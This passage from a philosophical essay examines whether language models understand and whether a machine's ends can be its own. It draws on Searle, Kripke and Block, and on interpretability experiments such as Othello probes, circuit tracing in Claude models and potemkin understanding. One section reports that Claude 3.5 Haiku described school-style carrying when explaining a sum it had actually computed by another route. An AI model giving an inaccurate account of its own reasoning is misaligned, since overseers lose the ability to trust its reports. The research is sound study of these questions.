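A person could fake any of these if he knew the question in advance, so a good test has to use new questions. The trainee could memorise the explanation, but he would probably be stuck when somebody asked about the second outlet. The marks also let us describe degrees of understanding. If he managed the second outlet and the gas bottle but missed the error in the manual, he would understand the matter better than he did on his first day but less well than the engineer.

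Block's machine would show every one of these marks for its full hour, so if the marks are only things to say, they can't fully define understanding. But Hills requires control over the reasoning, and the machine does no reasoning. It finds a reply about the second outlet the same way it finds a reply about the weather. To tell whether a real system has this control, we would want to know both its answers and how it produced them.

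### Does understanding have to be conscious?

A system might have all these abilities and feel nothing. Searle would not have called it a mind, because he thought that everything mental is connected with consciousness. *Theory of mind in utterance interpretation* describes his objection to psychologists who explain what we see or say by deep unconscious mental causes. In the 1990s he argued that an unconscious state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious. He thought a brain process that could never become conscious was just nerve cells firing. On this view, the engineer still understands the instruction when she is asleep only because she could wake up and think about it.

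Searle's argument starts from the fact that we always think of a thing in some particular way. A man who has never heard of H₂O can want water without wanting H₂O, although they are the same stuff. Searle claimed that nothing in the man's behaviour or nerve cells, described from the outside, makes his desire one for water rather than H₂O, and that only his conscious thoughts could. If so, a machine that could never be conscious could not want water or understand the word.

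The example doesn't support such a strong conclusion. If we offered the man a bottle labelled "H₂O", he might well refuse it, and his idea of water is linked to rivers, not hydrogen. Searle could say that such facts never fully settle how the man is thinking of water, just as Kripke's sceptic said they never settle whether somebody means plus or quus. But Kripke also considered whether meaning plus might be a special experience, like a headache, and pointed out that you couldn't work out from such a feeling that you should answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. So if outside facts leave the meaning open, it isn't obvious that a conscious experience would settle it.

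Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2024), in *Do artificial intelligence systems understand?*, also connect understanding with a conscious subject, but in a different way. They hold that understanding in the strong sense combines rules with intuition, meaning immediate perception without computation. They argue that we don't need to credit machines with this, since the steps of an algorithm are enough to explain what machines do. But Dennett's Martian could also explain everything the husband did without mentioning that he understood his wife, and we don't conclude from this that the husband failed to understand her. So being able to explain a system's behaviour without mentioning understanding doesn't show that the system has none.

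There is a more direct case that understanding involves experience. Galen Strawson imagined Jacques, who speaks French, and Jack, who doesn't, listening to the news in French. The same sounds reach their ears, but their experiences seem obviously different, and Strawson thought the difference was that Jacques has the experience of understanding. Readers can try something similar with the sentence "The old man the boats." Most people find it ungrammatical until they see that "man" is the verb and "the old" is its subject. Something seems to change when the meaning becomes clear, even though the letters look the same.

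Sceptics accept that something changes, but they put it down to sounds, pictures and feelings rather than a special experience of meaning. Jacques hears separate words where Jack hears a continuous stream, and he may picture what the newsreader describes or feel alarmed by it. When we work out the sentence about the boats, we say it to ourselves with a different rhythm and perhaps feel some relief. It is hard to decide who is right, because nobody can easily take away all the sounds, pictures and feelings to check whether an experience of meaning is left.

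Even if there is such an experience, it may not be what understanding is. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagined somebody watching another person write the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and suddenly saying that he can go on. Perhaps he has thought of the formula n² + n − 1, or perhaps he just feels confident. If he then writes 41, 55 and 71, we say that he understood. If he can't continue, his feeling was mistaken, however strong it was. He might also have continued correctly without any special feeling. The example suggests that understanding is an ability, which someone can have without feeling anything in particular.

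Psychologists have found that the feeling of understanding is often wrong. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday things such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out how these worked. After trying, people lowered their ratings. They had felt that they understood, and found out that they didn't when they tried to explain, which is one of the things on the epistemologists' list.

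Even if understanding is an ability, it seems to involve consciousness in one sense. Block later distinguished two things that people call consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, such as the taste of coffee. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning and for guiding what we say and do. The abilities on the list seem to require something like access, since the engineer couldn't use her knowledge of the tank to explain, predict and correct mistakes if it weren't available to her. The man who memorised Searle's rulebook lacked this access when he couldn't act on a note that said his coat was on fire. A machine could have access consciousness by Block's definition. It is much less clear why any of these abilities should need phenomenal consciousness.

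A philosopher can still insist that understanding a word requires its meaning to be present in one's experience. If that is right, the robot's good answers about valves and gas bottles would be evidence of understanding only if they were also evidence that it has experiences.

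## What do experiments show about understanding in language models?

To train a language model, engineers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a vector, adjusts the vectors to their context in a series of layers, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that came next in an enormous amount of text, and adjusts the network slightly each time to make the right token more likely. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, to give answers that people rate highly and, more recently, to write out its reasoning before it answers.

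This procedure doesn't determine how the network gets its predictions right. It might store phrases from its training text, rely on word associations like the ones that could solve Mitchell's sentence about the sports car, or build something like the engineer's model of the tank. On a familiar question, all of these could produce the same answer. This is a problem when researchers give language models tests of whether children understand false beliefs. In one such test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the child has to work out what she thinks is inside. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) report in *Understanding Large Language Models* that GPT-4 did as well as people on a collection of these tests, but the tests had already been published, so GPT-4 had probably seen them in training. When other researchers wrote new ones, it scored about ten percentage points below people.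 Some of its earlier success therefore probably came from memory, but the scores alone don't show how much.

### A board that nobody described

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) looked inside a small network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The network received each game as a row of tokens such as "A4" and "H6" and had to continue it with a legal move. The researchers did not give it the board, the rules or any information about which squares were next to each other.

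After the network was trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To check whether it had simply memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves, so that a quarter of all possible games were missing. That copy's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

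The network might have done this by using a long list of correlations between moves or by keeping track of the board. To find out which, Li and colleagues used probes. A probe is a separate, much simpler program that learns to predict a fact from the numbers inside a network at some moment. These probes predicted whether a given square was empty, black or white, which the experimenters knew from playing out the moves on a board. They trained the probes on some positions and tested them on others. A linear probe only multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, while a nonlinear probe is itself a tiny network. The table gives the percentage of squares that each kind of probe got wrong at the seventh of the network's eight layers.

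| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.7% | 26.2% |
| Trained on random legal games | 22.2% | 1.7% |

A probe that always guessed "empty" would be wrong about half the time. The probe did far worse on the untrained network than on the trained one. If it had worked out the board from the moves by itself, as a powerful probe might, it would have done equally well on both.

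*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) gives a simpler explanation for the poor results of linear probes, which had suggested that the network stored the board in some complicated form. Li and colleagues had looked for black discs and white discs. But the network has to find a move for black on one turn and for white on the next, so it is more useful for it to track which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. When the experimenters looked for that distinction, linear probes worked well too.

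A successful probe shows that the information is in the network, but not that the network uses it. Suppose an inspector at the gas plant notices that the valve shuts whenever the needle on a gauge passes 5. The needle may control the valve, or the pressure may move both separately. She can find out by pushing the needle past 5 herself and seeing whether the valve shuts.

Li and colleagues did much the same to the network. They paused its calculation, changed its internal numbers until the probe's output showed one square differently, such as a black disc instead of a white one, and let the calculation continue. Different moves are legal on the altered board, so if the network uses its board, it should now predict those moves. Over 1,000 positions, its predictions averaged 0.12 errors when judged by the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the change. Over another 1,000 positions that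 no legal game can reach, they averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. These unreachable positions provide the best evidence, because the network can't have memorised moves for positions that never occur.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on the game. They found that all seven learnt the layout of the board, with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and that the models learnt very similar features of the board, so the first result was not specific to one network.

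But Othello is a very small world, and the list of moves completely determines its state. Newspapers and novels don't fully specify the state of the real world, so a network that can track a board may still be unable to track a gas tank. The Othello network could also predict the moves of two supermarket chains competing for 64 sites by the same rules, just as the valve program could also control the gate of a concert hall.

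### Addition and rhymes

Models that people use every day are much larger and harder to examine. In 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for parts of the network out of components that were easier to interpret, and traced which components influenced which others as the model processed a single prompt. They then tested the resulting diagram by suppressing or adding components in the real model.

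When Haiku added 36 and 59, two processes ran side by side. One estimated the answer's approximate size. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, the method children learn at school.

Haiku used one method to add numbers but described a different one in its explanation. This is a problem for anyone who treats a good explanation as a sign of understanding, though people also give wrong explanations of what they did. The neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) mention experiments on "choice blindness" in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In these experiments, people choose one of two photographs, the experimenter secretly hands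 them the other, and many of them give reasons for choosing the one they were handed.

Haiku also planned ahead when it wrote verse. The researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Components for "rabbit" were active before Haiku produced the first word of its line. When the researchers suppressed them, Haiku wrote a different line, ending in "habit". The rhyme is a counterexample to the argument that a language model can't plan because it only ever predicts the next token. Predicting a token well can require preparing for one that comes much later.

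Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the explanations captured only part of what the model was doing. Most of Haiku's behaviour might work in other, perhaps messier, ways.

### A spider that nobody mentioned

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, examined later Claude models with a method that they could apply to any prompt. They were looking for representations that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the vector at one position in a text would change the network's final vectors, at that position and all later ones. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts. In symbols,

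J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t,

where h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and E stands for the average over positions and prompts. To read a vector from the middle of the network, they multiplied it by J_ℓ and applied the model's own last step, which gives every token a score. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that this vector would, on average, make the model more likely to use. In one particular text a vector might lead to a word for some accidental reason, so they needed the average.

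One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, "spider" appeared near the top of the list, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then replaced only the part of the vector that corresponded to "spider" with the part that corresponded to "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried this on 50 questions with a hidden middle step. The answer changed to fit the new step in 70 per cent of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

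Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether exchanging the animals had put a 6 into the answer directly, with no reasoning about ants. This could happen if the vector for "spider" already contains some "8", since the two often appear together in text. They exchanged the numbers as well, and found that the exchange of animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network, so the model was apparently using the animal before it had worked out the number.

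They also tested whether one representation could serve several purposes, as the engineer's idea of the tank does. When they replaced the representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, the model answered with China's. The method was less reliable across a wider range of countries, months, animals and numbers, working in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the replacement.

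In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So the model used different representations to answer questions about the language and to write in it.

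Gurnee and colleagues also compared their method with ordinary probes. They built a probe for the hidden middle step and split it into two parts. One part corresponded to words the model was ready to output and accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance. Swapping this part changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger remainder changed it in only 28 per cent, and in 6 per cent when they prevented the remainder from acting through the first part. Most of what the probe detected therefore had little effect on the answer, which they could discover only by intervening.

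Anthropic was studying its own models, so independent checks are important. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of language models, tried to repeat some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Writing alongside Dehaene and colleagues, he reports that he reproduced several of the main results but not those on poetry and arithmetic. He thought his team might have made a mistake, or that Qwen might not be capable enough. On questions with a hidden middle step, exchanging the answer always worked better than exchanging the middle step, as the sceptic about spiders would expect. Nanda suspected that his questions were too easy, and he still found the evidence for some kind of working memory overwhelming.

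Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. It can find only concepts named by a single token. It also produces an unstructured list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might all appear without any sign of how the model connects them. Such a list would not show whether a fire was heating a tank or a tank was heating a fire.

One can now imagine an experiment on the language model that advises the gas plant. Researchers could find the model's representation of the fire, replace it with one of a flood, and see whether the model still advised leaving the valve open. If the advice changed sensibly across many variations of the case, they would have evidence that the model had used the fire to reach its answer and had not just repeated a familiar sentence about valves.

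### Defining a rhyme and failing to write one

Other researchers have looked for cases where a model's apparent understanding fails. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues describe one involving GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. But when the researchers gave it a poem to complete in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme. When they then asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't. They named this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, façades that supposedly made empty places look inhabited.

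"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each relevant example 1 if it fits the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and calls the correct interpretation f*. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. For example, somebody who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore choose a small set of questions, called a keystone, that nobody with one of the usual misunderstandings could get entirely right. A system has potemkin understanding if its f agrees with f* on the whole keystone but differs from f* on some other example.

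This turns Kripke's puzzle about quus into a practical problem. A pupil who meant quus by "plus" would pass any arithmetic test that used only numbers below 57. Teachers don't worry about this, because no pupil means quus. We know much less about which strange functions a language model might have learnt, so an exam that is a good test of a pupil's understanding might not be a good test of the model's.

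Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to recognise examples, to produce its own, and to edit text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The models failed 40 per cent of the time when producing examples, and equally often when editing. They were wrong about 28 per cent of the time when recognising examples, which they did by answering yes-or-no questions. The study reports this as a "potemkin rate" of 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing.

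These failures would be less worrying if each model had its own consistent idea of the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues tested this by having models produce an example and then judge, in a separate conversation, whether it fit the concept. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, two of the first models to write out their reasoning before answering, scored 0.04 and 0.03.

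Those two models did worse on another test, in which each model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them, and graded its own answers. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.50 and o3-mini 0.66, where guessing would again score 1. In one question, one person's father's grandfather was the brother of another person's mother's grandfather. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered that the two people were third cousins, then disagreed with its own answer when grading it.

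Mancoridis and colleagues call this last score a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model might also approve its own wrong answers. But a model that knows what a cousin is can still give a wrong grade because it made a mistake in working out a family tree. A more general weakness is that the study defines potemkins by contrast with people but doesn't measure how often people fail the same tasks. The rhyme example is a convincing case of a mistake that nobody who understood the concept would make, but other concepts are less clear. One task was to decide whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a certain psychological bias, and plenty of people who can define the sunk cost fallacy fail to notice it in themselves.

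Some linguists had argued that language models lack the basic principles of language because they couldn't draw a correct diagram of a sentence's structure. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) answered that his five-year-old can't draw one either and speaks very well, and that "What counts is use!" This is a good reply to those linguists, but it makes potemkins look worse, because GPT-4o could state the rule for the rhyme but went wrong when using it.

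All the models in the potemkin study date from 2024 or early 2025, so its percentages don't describe models from late 2026. The failure with rhymes, at least, has become less general. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a line ending in "night", it had "fight" ready before it began the next line, and it finished the couplet correctly. But a couplet is easier than an ABAB verse, and one success doesn't show that models now use concepts as well as they define them.

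Some failures have a different cause from the one that first seemed likely. Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent in the popcorn test. The person can now see the popcorn, so the label shouldn't fool her, but GPT-3.5 often answered as if it would. Ullman concluded that models probably had no grasp of other people's beliefs. According to Keller and Eisenmann, later researchers found that many of these mistakes disappeared when they told the models that people can see what is inside a transparent bag. The models had still failed to understand something a child would, but it was a fact about bags rather than about other people's beliefs.

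### Good directions from a bad map

Keyon Vafa, who worked on the potemkin study, had earlier asked whether a network that predicts well must have a coherent picture of what it predicts. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), he and his colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks learnt to give directions that were almost always legal and led to the right place.

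The researchers used two tests for a coherent map. If two routes end at the same junction with the same destination ahead, the same turns should be possible afterwards, and the network should treat the routes alike. If they end at different junctions, some sequence of turns should be possible from only one of them, and the network should identify which one. The networks often failed both tests. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by one network's answers, it included streets that don't exist, some of them passing over others at impossible angles.

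The mistakes mattered when streets were unexpectedly closed. Vafa reported that closing 1 per cent of them reduced the network's accuracy from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent. An experienced taxi driver can go round a closed street because she knows where the other streets are. Philosophers count this ability to say what would happen if things were different as one mark of understanding, and a test on ordinary journeys would not have revealed that the network lacked it.

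Differences in training data explain much of the apparent contradiction between this result and the one from Othello. Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on random journeys had better maps than those trained on efficient ones, because random journeys include streets that efficient ones avoid. Similarly, Li and colleagues' best probe got 9.4 per cent of squares wrong in a network trained on championship games, compared with 1.7 per cent in one trained on random games. Part of this difference may come from the amount of data, since championship games are much scarcer. Still, the two studies together suggest that training a network to predict can produce either an accurate internal model or a patchwork that works on the usual cases, and that testing only those cases can't show which one it has.

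The researchers trained these small networks for the study, so the maps don't show that commercial models have the same problem. Improvements in commercial models don't show that it has gone away, either. The study gives reason not to infer an accurate model of the world from accurate predictions.

### Games without instructions

To test how a model handles new situations, researchers need situations it can't have met in training. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve all of the games, but the best score by a leading model at release was 0.50 per cent. Someone could have cited that score as evidence that language models only repeat what they have read.

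It did not last long. The foundation reported 30.16 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra got that score with the foundation's Standard harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. This harness is the same for every developer, so the foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare with other models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with another harness that used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. The difference between Astra's two scores therefore comes from the set-up, not from progress over time.

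The gap between those two scores raises the same question as the systems reply to the Chinese room. The same model did far better when it had help keeping track of its earlier play, much as the man in the room relies on scrap paper. If playing these games well requires understanding their rules, it may be more accurate to attribute that understanding to the model and its harness together. A person with a notebook can also solve problems she couldn't solve without one, and we usually say she understands them, because she can read her notes and knows what they are for.

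These scores are strong evidence that models can cope with unfamiliar rules, but weaker evidence about how they do it. A player could get a high score by forming a correct idea of the game, or by trying many moves and keeping whatever works. To tell which a model is doing, researchers would have to combine the games with experiments like those on Othello, changing the model's internal representation of a rule to see whether its moves change too.

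### Degrees of understanding

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023), Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer cited a 2022 survey that asked 480 researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Fifty-one per cent said yes. One side of the debate pointed to what the models could do, and the other replied that the models had no experience of the world and had learnt only how words go together. Mitchell and Krakauer thought both sides might be describing something real. They suggested that there could be more than one kind of understanding, with people relying on a small number of concepts and models on an enormous number of statistical connections, and that tests made for people might mislead when applied to models. The potemkin study later stated that last suggestion precisely.

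Beckmann and Queloz go further in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), because by then they had evidence from inside the models. They start from the idea that understanding consists in seeing connections, and distinguish three grades. A model has conceptual understanding if it forms a single internal feature that connects the many ways a thing can appear, as when the same feature responds to a bridge's name in several languages. It understands the state of the world if it connects such features into facts and tracks them as they change, as the Othello network does with its board. It has principled understanding, the highest grade, if it stops relying on separately memorised facts and finds a compact method that connects them.

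The standard example of the third grade is a small network that learns to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. At first it memorises the sums in its training data and fails on all others. Much later in training, it switches to a general method that treats the numbers as rotations, and then gets new sums right. We could reasonably describe this change as coming to understand the sums, and researchers can find it in the network's weights as well as in its answers.

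On this account, Vafa's taxi networks had some knowledge of the streets but no principle that connected them into one map. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that a model may run several mechanisms in parallel for the same task, with a general method alongside memorised facts and rough shortcuts. Haiku's addition is a mild example. If a model uses one mechanism to explain a rhyme scheme and another to write verse, it can explain the scheme correctly and still get it wrong in a poem. The experiments on potemkins and those on internal structure could therefore both be correct about the same model.

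The lowest grade is easy to reach, however. The robot's fire detector, F, turns on for flames of many shapes and from many angles, so it might count as having conceptual understanding of fire. Few people would say that a camera with such a detector understands anything. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that it understands extremely little, which is consistent with Dennett's view that understanding has no sharp boundary. Searle would say that all three of their grades describe competence rather than understanding.

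### Which positions the evidence affects

The experiments count against scepticism that depends on a claim about how the models work. The altered Othello boards and the exchanged spider are hard to explain if language models contain only surface statistics about which words go together, as some critics have said. Language models also differ from Block's machine. They are far too small to hold a table of conversations, and changing "France" to "China" in such a table would not produce the right capital, language and continent.

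The evidence also gives some support to the view that meaning is largely a matter of conceptual role, because it shows that connections between a model's internal states affect its output. It doesn't show that these states refer to anything. The network's board could equally describe the supermarkets, and "spider" could have the same role in the sum about legs even if nothing connected it to spiders.

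These experiments barely affect Searle's argument. The man in the room could carry out Gurnee's experiment by changing some of the numbers on his scrap paper halfway through a calculation. He would then hand out the Chinese symbol for 6 instead of the one for 8, and he still wouldn't know that the question had been about legs. Functionalists will reply, as before, that it doesn't matter what the man knows. They can now say much more about the organisation of the system he is running, but anyone who denies that organisation is enough for understanding has no reason to change their mind.

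The question of consciousness divides in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues found a small set of representations that a model can report, hold in mind and reason with, which is close to what Block called access consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache hold that in people, being conscious of something is just having it available in this way. They therefore think the results bear directly on whether a machine could be conscious, although they list several differences from the brain and urge caution. The results don't bear directly on that question for somebody who thinks experience is a further fact, beyond this availability. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on this, but one of their experiments shows why a model's own reports are little help in settling it. When they suppressed the model's most active reportable representations and asked it to describe its stream of consciousness, it wrote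 fluently but in a flat, mechanical style. It did the same when they asked it to imagine how a person feels on opening a letter from somebody she hasn't heard from in years. The suppression had removed the model's way of writing about anyone's experience, which would happen whether or not the model had any experience of its own.

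## What would make an end a system's own?

If our tools only extend our purposes, as Searle thought, a shop's automatic door serves only the shopkeeper's end. A robot that guards a plant's gas tank would likewise serve the plant owner's end, even if it understood gas tanks perfectly.

But the robot may serve the owner in a different way from the door. The relay at the plant only carries out the task of shutting the valve at 5 bar. If the manager tells the robot to keep the tank from bursting, it may choose to open the valve, cool the tank or put out the fire as a means to the end the manager has given it. The engineer keeps the tank from bursting because she doesn't want anyone to die. If she wants to prevent deaths for its own sake, that is one of her final ends, and keeping the tank intact is an instrumental end. She could also revise her final ends, as people sometimes do when they have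 children or lose their faith.

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, points out that engineers call a machine autonomous if it can choose its means without human help, as a self-driving car does in traffic. Philosophers usually follow Kant and mean something stronger, the ability to choose one's own goals. The car cannot choose a goal other than driving people around.

The engineer's concern for safety is also a strategic end. It organises her choices over many years and tasks, from the pipes she inspects to the jobs she turns down. The manager's instruction could organise the robot's work for just as long, so lasting a long time doesn't make an end the robot's own.

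### Does it matter where an end comes from?

A machine's ends could be its own even if somebody else put them there. Evolution and upbringing shape everybody's ends. The engineer didn't choose to be born with a fear of fire, and she got her sense of duty from her parents. If an outside origin disqualified an end, nobody would have any of their own. Dennett made the same point about meaning in his argument about the two-bitser.

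Continuing outside control is a better reason to deny that an end is a system's own. Sorbonne Université's *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* describes a proposal by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini that a thing has no mental states if somebody else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. A marionette may move exactly like a thief, but the puppeteer's plans explain each movement, so the marionette doesn't want to steal anything. Characters in novels lack mental states for the same reason.

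This condition rules out puppets but not much else. Even a simple chess engine passes, because its programmers can't foresee its moves, so their beliefs about particular moves don't explain them. The condition also doesn't help when somebody interferes once and then leaves. Suppose a rival company secretly gives the engineer a drug that makes her want the tank to burst. Nobody controls her afterward, but we would hesitate to call this desire her own. Her parents gave her desires too, but she could examine what they taught her and reject some of it, whereas the drug gave her no such chance. How an end arose, and what its owner can do about it now, seem to matter more than whether it came from outside.

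### The ends that predict behaviour

On the simplest account, a system has whatever ends best predict what it does. This is Dennett's intentional stance applied to ends. A good argument for it is that we find out about other people's ends by watching them, and it would be strange to demand more of a machine. If somebody walks to the fridge, finds no milk and puts on her coat, we conclude that she wants milk.

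But the same behaviour can fit many different ends. A chess program that always loses may be trying to win and failing, or it may be trying to lose. We could learn more by having it play a small child, because a program trying to lose would have to make worse moves. Even so, any record of behaviour perfectly serves at least one end, that of behaving in exactly that way. The account therefore needs a rule that favours simple ends that would predict new behaviour as well as old.

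An account that assigns ends by predicting behaviour also has trouble telling a system's own ends from borrowed ones. A spy may work in a bank for ten years, and we can predict what she does there by assuming that she wants the bank to prosper, even if she doesn't care whether it does. A defender of the account can reply that we should look at more situations, including those in which her real employer gives her orders. This is a good reply, and it suggests looking for a machine's ends in what it does when its instructions run out or conflict. But it doesn't help with a thermostat, which will keep an empty house at 20 degrees long after the owner has died. The end that predicts the thermostat's behaviour was the owner's, and nothing has happened to make it the thermostat's own. Behaviour therefore works better as evidence of a system's ends than as an explanation of what makes them its own.

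### The ends that reward has shaped

Dretske thought that only a system that learns can act, which rules out a thermostat. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains that Dretske's account of action is part of his theory of meaning. Behaviour counts as an action if the system has learnt to produce it in response to an internal state, partly because that state is correlated with something in the surroundings. Suppose a bird pecks at things at random and discovers that red pellets taste good. If it learns to peck whenever it sees them, eating them is then an action. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must have some internal state that tracks the season, but its change of colour isn't an action because the plant hasn't learnt it.

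In 1993 Dretske concluded that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because nothing could be both artificial and a product of learning. Machines now learn routinely, and Butlin thinks this makes Dretske's conditions too easy to meet. AlexNet, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, learnt to answer "panda" when its internal state was correlated with pictures of pandas. It meets all of Dretske's conditions, but it isn't trying to achieve anything.

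AlexNet's trainers used supervised learning. They supplied the correct label after each picture, and the network's answer had no effect on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, a system's only feedback is a numerical reward, and its actions affect the situation it faces next. To do well, it has to learn that some actions are worth taking only because of what they make possible later.

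In one common method, Q-learning, the system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action it corrects its estimate in the direction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number, usually slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

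Suppose a robot can earn 1 point by wiping a gauge or 10 points by opening a locked valve. To open the valve, it must first fetch a key, which earns nothing. All the robot's estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and for simplicity it corrects each estimate by the whole error. The first time it happens to fetch the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so nothing changes. It then opens the valve, gets 10 points, and raises its estimate for that action to 10. The next time it fetches the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so its estimate for fetching the key rises to 9. This is more than the 1 point for wiping the gauge, so the robot now chooses to fetch the key.

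Butlin argues that systems get goals in this way. The robot fetches the key because of what fetching it leads to, so we can explain the action by what it is for. A heart also does something useful, but it has only a function. Butlin thinks a goal belongs to a whole system that has learnt from how its actions turn out over several steps. He also includes systems that learn how their surroundings work and use this to look ahead. He excludes a planner whose programmers supplied its whole model of the world, because it has learnt nothing.

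On this account, whether a system has goals depends heavily on its history. Suppose engineers use supervised learning to make a second robot copy everything the first one does. It fetches the key at the same moments, but Butlin says it has no goals, because its training took no account of what fetching the key leads to. He also accepts that a creature assembled by lightning in a swamp would not at first be an agent. So the swamp copy of the engineer wouldn't even be acting when she left the valve open. The two robots' training really did differ, but if they are now alike inside and out, it is hard to believe that only one is trying to open the valve.

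Reward may also give a system a goal that means nothing to it. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man, now known as Radioman, who has an internal state that makes him turn on every radio he sees. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and sees nothing good about turning radios on. Even if years of reward had put him in this state, he would still have no reason to do it. As Sorbonne Université reports, Butlin used Radioman in 2024 to argue that having a goal isn't enough for having a desire. He thinks desires must also play a part in practical reasoning and come from a process that tends to make them fit together. For example, a person whose desires conflict gets frustrated and gives some of them up.

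Learning from reward therefore explains how a system can come to pursue an end that nobody is currently telling it to pursue. But the people who choose the reward may be using the system for their own purposes, as a circus trainer uses a bear. The bear really does want the fish, and it rides the bicycle to get it, not to benefit the trainer, who profits from the ride. A machine's learnt ends could be its own, as the bear's desire for fish is, or they could be more like Radioman's.

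### Having something to lose

The bear needs fish to stay alive, whereas nothing bad happens to the robot if it earns no points. Several philosophers and biologists think this is the important difference. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Hans Jonas argued that a living thing exists only by constantly taking in new matter and using it to rebuild itself. A stone goes on existing if nothing disturbs it, but an animal that stops doing anything dies. Its existence is therefore always at stake, which is why things can be good or bad for it.

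The biologist Francisco Varela, who with Humberto Maturana had described living things as systems that produce themselves, liked the example of a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Sugar is a molecule like any other, and it is food only because the bacterium needs it. Ezequiel Di Paolo saw that self-production alone doesn't explain why it is worse to be hungry than well fed, because a hungry bacterium is still producing itself. He added that a living thing must be able to detect when it is nearing the limits of what it can survive, and act to stay within them.

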